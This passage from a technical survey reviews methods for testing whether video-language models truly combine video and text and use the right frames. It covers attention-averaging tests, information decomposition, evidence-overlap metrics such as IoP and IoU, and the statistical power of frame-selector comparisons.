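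If a word's attention weights on two frames are 0.5 and 0.1, for example, QUAG changes both to 0.3. The word's total attention to the video is still 0.6, but it is now split equally between the frames. QUAG therefore tests whether the model needs to attend to particular tokens. It keeps the total attention between modalities the same, whereas attention knockout blocks the connection altogether.

Rawal and colleagues averaged pairs of quadrants in every fusion layer of two models, FrozenBiLM and JustAsk, without retraining them. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of their four data sets.

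| Condition | FrozenBiLM, ActivityNet-QA | FrozenBiLM, NeXT-QA | JustAsk, ActivityNet-QA | JustAsk, NeXT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.6 | 55.8 | 38.7 | 53.8 |
| Text only | 32.2 | 55.7 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| Video only | 0.1 | 20.2 | 2.6 | 39.1 |
| Averaged within each modality | 2.4 | 19.8 | 38.5 | 53.6 |
| Averaged between modalities | 32.3 | 56.0 | 38.3 | 53.5 |
| All attention to video averaged | 43.1 | 55.8 | 38.2 | 53.4 |
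| All attention to text averaged | 1.4 | 20.5 | 38.6 | 53.7 |

On ActivityNet-QA, averaging the attention between modalities lowered FrozenBiLM's accuracy to 32.3%, almost exactly its accuracy without the video. The benefit of the video seems to depend on selective attention across modalities. However, averaging all attention to video tokens, including attention from text tokens, lowered accuracy by only half a point. FrozenBiLM apparently needs video tokens to attend selectively to words, but it hardly needs either kind of token to attend selectively to frames. The pattern was the same on MSRVTT-QA, the third data set.

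FrozenBiLM's performance collapsed when Rawal and colleagues averaged attention within modalities, or to text, but this is weaker evidence about whether the model combines video and text. Averaging the attention among words damages the model's processing of the question, which would ruin a text-only model's answers too.

On NeXT-QA, FrozenBiLM did no better with the video than without it, even on ATP-Hard, a subset in which more of the questions require several frames. Gemini 3.6 Flash did far better on NeXT-QA with the video, so the data set alone doesn't explain FrozenBiLM's result.

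No form of averaging lowered JustAsk's score by more than half a point on any data set, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that the model does not learn to align and fuse the modalities. The results seem to support a narrower claim, that JustAsk does not need its fusion layers to choose among tokens. It does use the video, since it scored about ten points higher on ActivityNet-QA with the video than without it. The average of many frames can still convey what a clip is about, and later steps can combine that average with the question.

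To test QUAG, Rawal and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data in which they controlled how much the two modalities' contents were mixed. Averaging the attention between modalities increased the error more when the contents were more mixed. QUAG requires access to the model's attention weights, so it can't be used on most commercial systems.

### CLAVI

Finding that a model does not combine video and text is weak evidence that it can't, if the questions don't require it to. Rawal and colleagues therefore built CLAVI, a test set of 6,018 videos and 114,342 yes-or-no questions about the order of events. They started from home videos with marked actions and made second versions with the order changed. If the original shows someone taking food and then holding clothes, the second version swaps the two segments. Questions also come in pairs, such as "Did holding clothes happen before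 taking food?" and the same question with "after". Changing either the video or the question reverses the correct answer. As with sarcasm, the answer depends on whether two things agree, here the order shown and the order asked about.

Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the change gives the same answer twice, so it gets half the individual answers right but scores zero on consistent accuracy. Flipping a coin for each answer would score 25%. Control questions, such as whether an action occurs at all, do not require the model to track order.

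Four models trained on CLAVI reached 72% to 81% ordinary accuracy, corrected for the unequal numbers of yes and no answers. The table shows their consistent accuracy in percent.

| Model | Control, video changed | Order, video changed | Order, question changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustAsk | 98.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| FrozenBiLM | 93.2 | 54.1 | 57.2 |
| Singularity-Temporal | 92.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| All-in-one+ | 98.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

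On questions about order, three of the models nearly always gave the same answer after the change, and they scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing. FrozenBiLM had barely used the video on NeXT-QA but did much better on these questions, which suggests that it can learn to combine video and text when its training data require it.

Rawal and colleagues caution that a high score on CLAVI does not prove that a model combines the inputs, since no data set is free of bias. For instance, swapping segments leaves visible cuts in the video, though the balanced design should prevent a model from using the cuts alone to answer. They also tested FrozenBiLM with its video tokens averaged before the attention calculation. Consistent accuracy on questions about order fell to 3.6% when the video changed and 23% when the question changed, while accuracy on the control questions rose to about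 99%. FrozenBiLM therefore relied on distinct frames to answer questions about order, as it should.

### Dividing information into parts

Partial information decomposition, or PID, asks how much the video and the text each tell about the answer and how much they tell only together. It measures information in bits. If two answers are equally likely, learning which one is correct provides one bit. For video V, text T and answer Y, PID divides the total information into four parts, none of them negative:

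I(V, T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S

R is redundant information that the video and the text each supply on their own. U_V and U_T are the information unique to the video and the text, respectively. S is synergy, the information available only from both together. The video alone provides R + U_V, and the text alone provides R + U_T.

In the sarcasm data, half the clips are sarcastic, so the label has one bit of entropy. The words predict the label correctly 80% of the time, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits, of uncertainty. The text alone therefore provides 0.28 bits. The face alone provides no information, so the redundancy R and the video's unique information U_V are both 0, and all 0.28 bits are unique to the text. The face and words together determine the label, so they provide the full one bit, and the remaining 0.72 bits are synergy.

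These figures describe the data and any model that always gives the correct label. To study any other model, Y must be the model's output instead of the correct label. If a model calls all praise sarcastic, for example, the text provides the full bit of information about Y, and synergy is zero.

Usually the video and the text each provide some information about the answer on their own, which makes the parts harder to find. Researchers can measure the information in the video, in the text and in both together, but these three quantities do not determine the four parts. To calculate the parts, researchers need an additional definition, and more than one is in use.

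One common definition considers every way of pairing video with text that preserves each modality's statistical relation to the answer. Synergy is the information the two inputs together provide about the answer in the real data, minus the least they provide under any of these pairings. Another definition, called I_min, measures how much information each input provides about each possible answer and counts the smaller amount as redundant.

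The two definitions can disagree completely. Suppose the label records both whether the face is flat and whether the words are praise, and all four combinations are equally common. Each input then supplies a different one of the label's two bits. The first definition gives one bit unique to the video, one unique to the text and no synergy. I_min gives one redundant bit, one bit of synergy and nothing unique, because it compares only how much information each input provides about the label, not whether that information is the same.

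### Estimates from real models

Exact calculation works for four kinds of clip but not for embeddings, the lists of thousands of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) groups the text, image and output embeddings into clusters and counts how often each text cluster and each image cluster occurs with each output cluster. It uses the first definition, which requires the least informative pairing of text and image, and finds that pairing by iterative proportional fitting. For each output cluster, the algorithm takes a table with text clusters as rows and image clusters as columns, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the counts. It then updates the starting tables and repeats the rescaling until the result stabilizes.

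The estimates agreed with theory on simple logical rules, including one where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ. But Amit and colleagues reduced the four parts to a contribution score, which divides each modality's unique information by the total unique information from both and leaves out synergy. On the sarcasm labels, the score would be 100% for text and 0% for video, although the face reverses the meaning of the words.

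The scores are also hard to interpret. For the four models tested, text contributed between 54% and 61% on questions about images. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with meaningless filler, its contribution fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%, and when they added noise to the images, the images' contribution rose from 42.6% to 44.9%. They acknowledge that spurious correlations and noise in the embeddings can affect the estimates.

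*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses the same definition but a different estimator, which trains small neural networks to find the least informative pairing. It uses multiple-choice questions and takes the model's probability for each option as Y, so the outputs don't need to be clustered. Each model answers with both inputs, then with the image or the text replaced by random numbers with the same average and spread as real embeddings.

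Across 26 models, those with more synergy tended to be more accurate on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture. The rank correlations were 0.75 and 0.74, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on synergy and accuracy. The correlation was weaker on medical questions (0.43) and on Reefknot, another test of false descriptions (0.36, which could be chance). InternVL and Qwen models had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on information unique to the text.

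Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image, with correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This supports interpreting synergy as use of the image, though part of the correlation may arise because accurate models have more accuracy to lose. Xiu and colleagues note that their results are correlational and depend on using random numbers in place of a missing input.

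Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested two LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA and found that about 82% of the information at the last layer was unique to language. They report synergy below 2%, but their own figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B range from about 2.5% to 11%, depending on the question type. Xiu and colleagues analysed the same model on other data sets and found that synergy rose sharply at the last layer while language-unique information fell.

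The two groups may disagree largely because they measured different things. Wu and colleagues estimate how much information the image tokens and question tokens at each layer contain about the correct label. By the last layers, the question tokens have absorbed information from the image, which the estimate can count as unique to language. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how much came from the words of the question. Xiu and colleagues instead read a provisional answer from each layer and decompose the information about that answer.

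Wu and colleagues also use I_min, and they compress the embeddings and assume they follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their totals are too large to be literal amounts of information about the answer. GQA has about 1,800 candidate answers, which allows at most 10.8 bits, yet the totals for LLaVA-1.5-7B range from about 14 to 32. Wu and colleagues describe the estimates as a proxy. Comparing layers under the same procedure may still be useful, but their percentages cannot be compared with those from another estimator.

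All these results come from still images. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys information theory in multimodal learning. The open problems it lists include estimation for high-dimensional data and the lack of standardised evaluation.

### When the interaction is a shortcut

The size of an interaction also depends on the test data. If only 2% of the faces in the sarcasm collection were smiling, the model that follows the correct rule would lose two points under EMAP, and synergy would be 0.14 bits, compared with 0.72 at 20%. If 80% were smiling, the link between words and label would reverse, and praise would usually signal sincerity, but the EMAP drop and the synergy would be the same as at 20%.

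A large interaction also doesn't show that the model combined the right features. Suppose the sarcasm clips come from two television channels, and every flat face appears under the first channel's logo and every smile under the second's. A model could ignore faces and still be right on every clip by learning that praise is sarcastic under the first logo and complaints are sarcastic under the second. A model that compares the face with the words would give the same output for every pairing of video and text, so EMAP would give both models the same 20-point drop. Both would also have 0.72 bits of synergy. QUAG might correctly show that the model using logos relies on attention between video and text. Only clips that show a flat face under the second logo, or a smile under the first, would distinguish the two models.

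## Whether the selected frames contain the evidence

A model can combine video and text and still take its video features from the wrong part of the clip. To check for this, people mark an evidence span, the stretch of video that is sufficient to answer each question, and measure how much of the model's selection falls inside it. High overlap shows that the selection contains the evidence, but the model's answer may still not depend on that evidence.

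### Marking the evidence

Several recent papers run this check on NExT-GQA, a data set that Xiao, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2023). They built it from the validation and test questions of NExT-QA, leaving out descriptive questions, such as where a scene takes place, because the answer is often visible throughout the video. According to *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024), about 57% of the remaining test questions ask why or how something happens, and 43% concern the order or timing of events.

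Thirty annotators spent about two months marking start and end times, working from each question and its correct answer. At least two people marked each question, and a further check settled the final span. This produced 10,531 spans for 8,911 questions. In the test set, the average span lasts 6.7 seconds and the average video lasts 39.5 seconds.

Annotators had to mark everything that showed the answer, plus enough context to interpret it. If the answer appeared several times, they marked each occurrence. If the question mentioned one event but the answer was in another at a different time, they marked only the answer. A model may need to find the event in the question before it can find the answer, but its score drops if it also selects that event.

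Annotators who already know the answer mark the moments that would persuade a person, but other moments may be equally good evidence. If a baby falls and then cries, an annotator would probably mark the fall as the reason for the crying. A model might instead select the moment ten seconds later when a parent rubs the baby's knee, and infer the fall from that. The inference could be sound, but the model's selection would count as a miss.

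### Scoring the overlap

Two ratios are commonly used. Intersection over prediction (IoP) measures how much of the selection is evidence. Intersection over union (IoU) also accounts for evidence that the selection missed.

IoP = length of the overlap / length of the selection

IoU = length of the overlap / total length covered by the selection, the evidence or both

Suppose the evidence runs from 10 to 20 seconds and the model selects the span from 12 to 32 seconds. The overlap is 8 seconds, the selection is 20 seconds long, and the evidence and selection together cover 22 seconds. IoP is 8/20 = 0.40 and IoU is 8/22 = 0.36.

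Grounded accuracy (Acc@GQA) is the share of all questions for which the answer is correct and IoP is at least 0.5. In this example, a correct answer would not count toward this score. The table compares other selections for the same evidence in a 40-second video.

| Selection (seconds) | IoP | IoU | Share of evidence covered | Correct answer passes Acc@GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–32 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 80% | No |
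| 12–20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 80% | Yes |
| 15–16 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% | Yes |
| 0–40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | No |

Xiao, Yao and colleagues chose IoP because a single frame can be enough to answer a question. But under IoP, a broad selection fails when the evidence is short. If the evidence lasts 6.7 seconds, the average, any selection longer than 13.4 seconds fails, even if it contains all the evidence needed to answer. A tester should therefore also report the share of the evidence that the selection covers.

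Selectors that pick separate frames create a further problem, because the frames must first be converted into a time window. For SeViLA, Xiao, Yao and colleagues used the shortest window that contains all the chosen frames. Frames at 12 and 32 seconds would therefore produce the failing window in the example, even though one of them shows the evidence.

### Answer accuracy and grounded accuracy

The video-language models that Xiao, Yao and colleagues first tested were not built to report their evidence, so the researchers derived a window from each model's attention. They took the frame with the most attention and extended the window to nearby frames that also scored highly. FrozenBiLM answered 69.1% of the test questions correctly, but its grounded accuracy was 15.8%, so only about 23% of its correct answers came with a matching window. (The paper's introduction describes the 16% as a share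 of the correct answers, but the results table gives it as a share of all questions.) On a tenth of the test data, people answered 93.3% of the questions correctly, with a grounded accuracy of 82.1%.

FrozenBiLM's result looks even weaker against a baseline that picks a single instant at random. The marked spans cover about a fifth of the video, so a random instant would fall inside one about 20% of the time and then have a perfect IoP. Combined with FrozenBiLM's answers, random instants would give a grounded accuracy of about 14%, if hits were equally common for right and wrong answers. The paper gives 1.7% for random guessing, but that baseline's IoP and IoU are identical, as they would be if its window were always the whole video. Random instants are the fairer comparison because FrozenBiLM's own windows were probably short, given their mean IoU of only 0.07.

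FrozenBiLM received 32 frames from each video, and these covered nearly all the marked moments. Its low score shows only that its attention seldom peaked at those moments. Its accuracy fell by less than one point when the researchers sampled frames only from outside the marked moments, which is stronger evidence that it did not need them.

Grounded accuracy can also rise because a model answers more questions correctly, even if its windows don't improve. Dividing grounded accuracy by answer accuracy separates the two effects, because it gives the share of correct answers that have a matching window. One version of VGT, another model in the comparison, answered only 50.9% of questions correctly and had a grounded accuracy of 12.7%, lower than FrozenBiLM's. But 25% of VGT's correct answers had a matching window, slightly more than FrozenBiLM's 23%.

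The gap has narrowed since 2023, but it remains large. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model called GroundFormer without evidence labels. *DiffGround* (Lee, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o without further training. It picks eight frames, has GPT-4o answer and identify the frames that support its answer, and then expands those frames into longer windows.

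| System | Answer accuracy (%) | Grounded accuracy (%) | Correct answers with a matching window | Mean IoP | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM, windows from attention (2023) | 69.1 | 15.8 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| GroundFormer (2026) | 61.7 | 21.5 | 35% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o, evenly spaced frames (2026) | 77.9 | 30.5 | 39% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| DiffGround before widening (2026) | 78.7 | 38.5 | 49% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
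| DiffGround (2026) | 78.7 | 35.0 | 44% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| People | 93.3 | 82.1 | 88% | 0.72 | 0.61 |

People reached a mean IoU of only 0.61, which suggests that even careful viewers disagree about where evidence starts and ends, so 1.0 is not a realistic target. The systems also differ greatly in size. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show what the newest models could do.

Which version of DiffGround looks better depends on the choice of ratio. Widening the windows lowered grounded accuracy from 38.5% to 35.0% under the IoP condition, but raised it from 24.5% to 32.0% when Lee and colleagues instead required an IoU of at least 0.3. They set the parameter that controls segment length according to the average length of the marked evidence in each data set, so the windows depend partly on the labels. They also describe DiffGround as the state of the art, but their comparison omits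 *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026), which reports a lower grounded accuracy (32.1%) and a higher mean IoU (0.31).

### Windows that do not reflect what the predictor used

A system can report a video window from a module, often called a grounding head, that has little connection to the features behind its answer. The head may be trained separately or receive only a weak signal from the question. Overlap scores then measure how well the head finds evidence, while the predictor may rely on something else.

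Asking several questions about the same video can show whether a head's choice of window depends on the question. Seo and colleagues calculated the average IoU between the windows for different questions. It was 0.21 for the marked evidence, but 0.86 and 0.89 for two earlier methods, NG+ and CRA-GQA, whose windows barely changed with the question. FrozenBiLM with NG+ still had a grounded accuracy of 17.5%, so a fixed window is another useful baseline.

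Seo and colleagues attribute the problem to how these methods feed the question to the grounding head, which receives it as a single token among the tokens for all the frames and then pools them together. In GroundFormer, the question affects the frame features before the model chooses a window. The average IoU between its windows was 0.28, close to the figure for the marked evidence. But the correlation between its overlaps and those in the labels was only 0.12, so it often varied the window without matching which questions shared evidence. Individual examples can hide this problem. *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (2022) shows examples where the window changes with the question, but draws them from correct predictions.

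DiffGround selects its window after GPT-4o has proposed an answer. GPT-4o first describes the actions it thinks are the answer, based on the question and evenly spaced frames. The system uses this description and the question to find matching frames. GPT-4o then gives the letter of its answer and lists the frames that support it. The printed prompts include the answer options, although the paper states that the model does not see them. GPT-4o could therefore guess an answer from the wording and then find frames to match. The listed frames may help a user verify the answer, but a good overlap score would not show that GPT-4o used them to reach it.

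A poor score can also come from the output format. When Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL, answer accuracy was still 74.8%, but grounded accuracy fell to 23.7%. Qwen often listed the same frame numbers, such as "1, 2", whatever the video showed, so the raw outputs are worth reading too.

Even if a model selects exactly the right window, that doesn't show which feature in the window it used. In the sarcasm clips from two television channels, a model that relies on the logo and one that relies on the face could select the same seconds. Overlap scores could not distinguish them unless the clips also included cases where the logo and the face indicated different answers.

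### Questions that need several scenes

When a NExT-GQA question has several marked spans, the score uses only the one that best matches the selection. This is reasonable if any one span is enough to answer the question, but not if the answer requires all of them. The distinction matters little for NExT-GQA, where about 90% of the questions have a single span, but it matters more for long videos.

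Li, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *KFS-Bench*, marked evidence for 2,179 questions from LongVideoBench and Video-MME, whose videos last up to about an hour. Stretches of video that supply the same information belong to one scene, and covering any of them is enough. Stretches that supply different necessary information belong to different scenes, and a good selection covers every scene. Two ratios describe the result:

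key frame rate = selected frames inside the evidence / all selected frames

scene hit rate = scenes with at least one selected frame / all necessary scenes

If a question needs two scenes and all eight selected frames come from one of them, the key frame rate (the share of selected frames that are evidence) is 100%, but the scene hit rate is 50%. The key frame rate alone would not show that the selector missed a scene.

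One frame from a long scene may also be too little. The researchers therefore define a stricter measure, balanced scene recall, which counts a scene only if it contains enough of the selected frames that fall inside the evidence. The required number is either an equal share of those frames or a share proportional to the scene's length, whichever is smaller, rounded down with a minimum of one. With eight such frames and scenes of 10 and 30 seconds, the short scene needs two frames and the long one needs four. A selection with seven frames from the short scene and one from the long scene includes both scenes, but its balanced scene recall is 50%.

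Their overall score is the geometric mean of the key frame rate, balanced scene recall and a measure of how evenly the frames are distributed, so a very low value on any of the three pulls the whole score down. The researchers chose these measures after testing which selections helped models answer correctly, so the score partly reflects what worked for those models. Accuracy alone would be a poor substitute, because InternVL3-8B still answered 53.8% of the Video-MME questions correctly when none of its frames came from the evidence.

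What the score means also depends on how the key frames were chosen. *Select Less, Reason More* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the frames, question and correct answer, and had it propose up to eight key frames. Human reviewers then removed irrelevant ones. Since the reviewers only removed frames, the labels omit any evidence GPT-4o overlooked, and a selector would lose points for choosing frames that contain it.

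The researchers used these labels to train a model to select frames. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if the IoU between selected and marked frames was at least 0.5, and a reward of 0.5 if it was lower. A wrong answer earned −1. The model also received a separate reward equal to the IoU. Removing the IoU condition from the reward for correct answers lowered accuracy on LongVideoBench from 59.8% to 57.8%, which suggests that the labels helped. But the main results include only answer accuracy, so they do not directly support the claim that the model learned to select purer evidence. Testing that claim would require overlap scores on new videos, preferably with evidence that people had marked independently of GPT-4o.

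### Agents that answer without support

An agent leaves a record of what it searched for, which clips it retrieved and what its tools returned. *VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks this record in two ways. An answer is temporally grounded if any retrieved clip has an IoU of at least 0.05 with the marked evidence. It is semantically grounded if a language model judges that the tool outputs support the answer. The paper then calculates the share of correct answers that fail each test.

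The IoU threshold of 0.05 is very low. A 200-second clip that contains 10 seconds of evidence passes, although 95% of it is irrelevant. But a 10-second clip from a 300-second evidence span fails with an IoU of 0.03, even if it shows the answer clearly. The test also uses the best match among all retrieved clips, so an agent can pass by retrieving many clips.

Semantic grounding can catch an agent that retrieved the right clip but ignored or misunderstood it. However, the tool outputs are often captions, which can be wrong, so the judge may correctly find that a caption supports an answer when the video does not.

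Qiu and colleagues trained two agents with rewards based on the final answer. Accuracy rose steadily, while temporal grounding improved much more slowly. They also grouped the searches of two existing agents, VideoAgent and DrVideo, by length. As searches got longer, temporal grounding soon levelled off and semantic grounding declined. Qiu and colleagues argue that a long, cluttered record makes an agent more likely to guess a plausible answer. Harder questions may also lead to longer searches, so the comparison does not establish that length causes the decline.

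Qiu and colleagues propose separating the search from the answer. A planner looks for clips, and the system answers only if an inspector, given the question and the retrieved evidence, judges that evidence sufficient. They report better accuracy and closer agreement with the evidence on four benchmarks. But the inspector is also a video-language model, and it could approve weak evidence because the wording of the question already suggests an answer. Giving it clips from unrelated videos would show how often this happens.

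## Whether the answer depends on which frames are selected

Even when the selected frames contain the marked evidence, the answering model may not use it. To find out, a tester changes which frames are selected but keeps the answering model, the number of frames, the prompt and the grader the same. If accuracy does not change, then even a sensible-looking selection made no measurable difference on those questions.

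The result depends on which frames the tester substitutes for the selected ones. Substituting evenly spaced (uniform) frames tests whether the selector is better than no selector, and random frames test much the same thing. Substituting the frames that the selector ranks lowest tests whether the answers depend on the frames at all, which is an easier test to pass.

### Most relevant against least relevant frames

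*TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested eight open models, with 256 million to 8 billion parameters, on six benchmarks, giving them either the 32 highest-scoring or the 32 lowest-scoring frames. It scored each frame with SigLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a text. It took frames from different seconds where possible so that neither set would cluster in one shot.

Their Frame Selection Sensitivity (FSS) is calculated for each question:

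FSS = (models correct with the best frames − models correct with the worst frames) / number of models

If six of the eight models are right with the best frames and three with the worst, FSS is 3/8, or 0.375. Ok and Lee count a question as frame-sensitive if FSS is above 0.15 or below −0.15, so the number of correct models must differ by at least two. A negative score means the frames SigLIP rated as relevant made the answers worse. For the question "Did the yellow object leave the scene?", for example, SigLIP gives higher ratings to frames that show the object, but the answer depends on frames where it is gone.

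A question's Language Independence Score (LIS) is the share of models that answer it incorrectly when a plain grey image replaces every frame. Ok and Lee set aside questions with an LIS of 0.5 or less, because at least half the models can answer them from the text. They call the remaining frame-sensitive questions "temporally sensitive", and these make up 5.5% to 31.0% of each benchmark.

The table gives the average accuracy of the eight models in percent. SigLIP ranked the frames in the "worst" column using the question and the correct answer.

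| Benchmark | Worst frames | Uniform frames | Best frames, ranked by question | Best frames, ranked by question and correct answer | Temporally sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 47.4 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 5.5% |
| NExT-QA | 56.8 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 7.3% |
| EgoSchema | 32.7 | 38.1 | 34.2 | 39.2 | 19.2% |
| LongVideoBench | 41.4 | 45.2 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 19.5% |
| Video-MME | 38.6 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 25.6% |
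| MLVU | 44.1 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 57.3 | 31.0% |

On Video-MME, the best frames beat the worst by about 11 points, mostly because the worst frames are so unhelpful. Uniformly sampled frames beat the worst by 7.7 points, and the best frames beat uniform ones by only 3.4. That ranking used the correct answer, which a real selector does not have. When SigLIP had only the question, its frames did no better than uniform ones on Video-MME and 3.9 points worse on EgoSchema, though they did 3.4 points better on MLVU. The columns may not cover the same questions, so differences of a point or less mean little.

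The shares of temporally sensitive questions are approximate because chance probably explains some of the sensitivity. If answers flipped at random between the two sets of frames, positive and negative scores would be equally common. Before Ok and Lee removed the questions answerable from text, scores above 0.15 were 2.9 to 5.9 times as common as scores below −0.15, so chance cannot explain most of the sensitivity.

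FSS also misses questions about time that can be answered from many different sets of frames. Of 48 questions that FSS had classed as insensitive, an annotator judged that 48% needed information about time. Ok and Lee do not claim that their subsets measure temporal reasoning.

They also estimate how much a perfect selector could gain. They try up to 50 windows of 32 consecutive frames and count a question as correct if any window produces the right answer. On Video-MME this raises accuracy from 46.4% to 73.9%. Much of this gain may be luck, because a model that answers a multiple-choice question up to 50 times has more chances to guess correctly. Accuracy rises by 25.1 points even on questions that FSS classes as insensitive to the choice of frames.

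### Selectors against uniform frames

In a single-author preprint, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) compared four training-free frame selectors with uniform sampling on all 900 questions about Video-MME's long videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered every question from eight frames. Three of the selectors use selection rules that Lin ported from the published systems AKS, KeyScore and VideoTree. The fourth, which Lin calls the cascade, narrows the candidate frames in stages, then fills four of the eight places with evenly spaced frames.

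| Frames | Accuracy (%) | Difference from uniform (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 46.2 | – | – |
| AKS rule | 48.1 | +1.9 | −1.2 to +5.0 |
| VideoTree rule | 47.8 | +1.6 | −1.6 to +4.8 |
| Cascade | 47.4 | +1.2 | −1.7 to +4.1 |
| KeyScore rule | 47.1 | +0.9 | −2.2 to +4.0 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With a second answering model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the cascade scored 0.7 points below uniform frames. On 500 EgoSchema questions, all four selectors scored 0.2 to 4.0 points below uniform frames.

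These results provide little evidence about the published systems. AKS was designed to select more than eight frames, and when limited to eight, its official code returned none for any of the 100 videos Lin checked. Lin therefore substituted a simpler rule that takes the best frame from each of 32 time bins and keeps the top eight. The VideoTree port leaves out the captions and the language model that guides the original search. KeyScore is Lin's own earlier method, and its port does reproduce the original scores.

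The cascade had faults too. One of its tools for proposing frames was not installed, and the program skipped it without a warning. Another looked for motion only in the first 4,096 frames, less than three minutes of a typical video. Half of the final frames were sampled uniformly, so the cascade had limited room to do better or worse than uniform sampling.

A weak baseline can make a selector look good. Lin's uniform sampling rule always included the first frame, so with a budget of one frame it chose only that frame, often a title or a black screen. The cascade beat this baseline by 10 points on the first 200 questions. On all 900 questions its lead shrank to 2.7 points, and taking the middle frame scored 2.4 points higher than the cascade.

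### How many questions a comparison needs

Lin first tested the cascade with eight frames on 200 questions, where it scored 3.5 points higher than uniform sampling. It corrected 22 answers that were wrong with uniform frames but made 15 right answers wrong.

McNemar's test, which Lee also used to compare models, is based on only these 37 questions. If neither set of frames were better, each question would be equally likely to favour either set. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would then occur about a third of the time (p = 0.32), so the result is compatible with no effect.

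The same count shows how large an effect would have to be for the test to detect it reliably. By chance alone, the difference between gains and losses typically varies by about the square root of the number of disagreements, here √37, or about 6 questions. To find a significant difference 80% of the time, the true effect must be about 2.8 times that size:

smallest reliably detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(gained + lost) / total questions

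With 200 questions, the detectable effect is 2.8 × √37 / 200, or 8.5 points, which is more than twice the observed gain. At the same rate of disagreement, 900 questions would reduce it to about 4 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take about 3,600 questions. Smaller effects can still be significant, but a test will usually miss them.

Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the 900 to see how much the result depends on the sample. The cascade's estimated effect ranged from −4.0 to +6.5 points in the middle 95% of draws. It had the opposite sign to the effect on all 900 questions in 35.8% of draws and was significant in only 2.8%. The sign changed often partly because the effect on all 900 was small, at 1.2 points. If the true gain were 5 points, a similar sample would show a loss only about 5% of the time.

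A nonsignificant result does not establish that two sets of frames are equally good. Showing that requires an equivalence test, in which the tester chooses the smallest difference that would matter and then checks whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. The 90% interval for the difference must lie inside the chosen margin. For the cascade, that interval runs from −1.2 to +3.7 points, which fits within a margin of 5 points but not 3. On Video-MME, all four selectors passed at 5 points and none passed at 3.

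Lin chose 5 points because it is the top of the 1-to-5-point range of gains that, by Lin's account, selection papers usually report. The test therefore rules out a gain of 5 points but not most of the smaller gains in that range. AKS's developers, for instance, reported gains of 0.9 to 2.3 points on Video-MME with 32 or 64 frames. Lin's estimate for the ported rule, though uncertain, is 1.9 points, which falls between those figures.

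### Checking that only one thing changed

A controlled comparison can still fail if the program does not match its label. Lin also tested whether adding a speech transcript to the prompt helps, using clips from XD-Violence and UCF-Crime, two collections of violent and criminal events. Selected frames with transcripts scored 4.0 and 3.5 points higher than uniform frames without them. Pooling these results with those from the first 200 Video-MME questions gave a gain of 4.7 points, which looked highly significant (p = 0.0017).

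But nobody had made transcripts for the 400 crime and violence clips, and the program ran anyway without inserting any text. The "transcript" condition therefore gave the same result as the cascade alone on all of them. Such complete agreement strongly suggests that the intended change never happened. Recording how much text or how many frames each run received would also have revealed the problem.

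Lin then made the transcripts and ran the test again. On XD-Violence, placing the text after the question lowered accuracy from 91% to 81%, while placing it before the question left accuracy at 91%. On UCF-Crime, accuracy fell from 85% to 72% with the text in either position. The UCF-Crime footage is silent, but the speech recogniser produced words for it anyway, repeating "thank you for watching" in 160 of 200 transcripts.

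On the 900 Video-MME questions, placing the transcript first raised accuracy from 46.2% to 50.7% with uniform frames and from 47.4% to 50.2% with the cascade's frames. A tester who compared only the cascade's frames with transcripts against uniform frames without them might have credited the selector with a gain that came from the text. Running all four combinations avoids that mistake. Lin chose to vary the text's position only after seeing the other results and did not adjust for multiple tests, so these gains are less certain than their p-values suggest.

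Differences in the candidate frames can also confound a comparison. With Qwen2-VL-7B, adding transcripts appeared to improve the cascade by 3.2 points (p = 0.007), but the run with transcripts chose from 198 candidate frames and the run without them from 132. When Lin repeated the transcript run with 132 candidates, the gain disappeared.

The largest improvement in the audit came from changing the answering model. On MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.1% without sound and VideoLLaMA2-AV, which also takes audio, scored 81.2%. It would be natural to attribute the 15-point gain to the sound. Lin checked this on a subset of 1,799 questions, weighted to match the full set:

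| Model and soundtrack | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, no audio input | 67.0 | – |
| VideoLLaMA2-AV, silence | 80.9 | 92% |
| VideoLLaMA2-AV, another video's sound | 77.5 | 69% |
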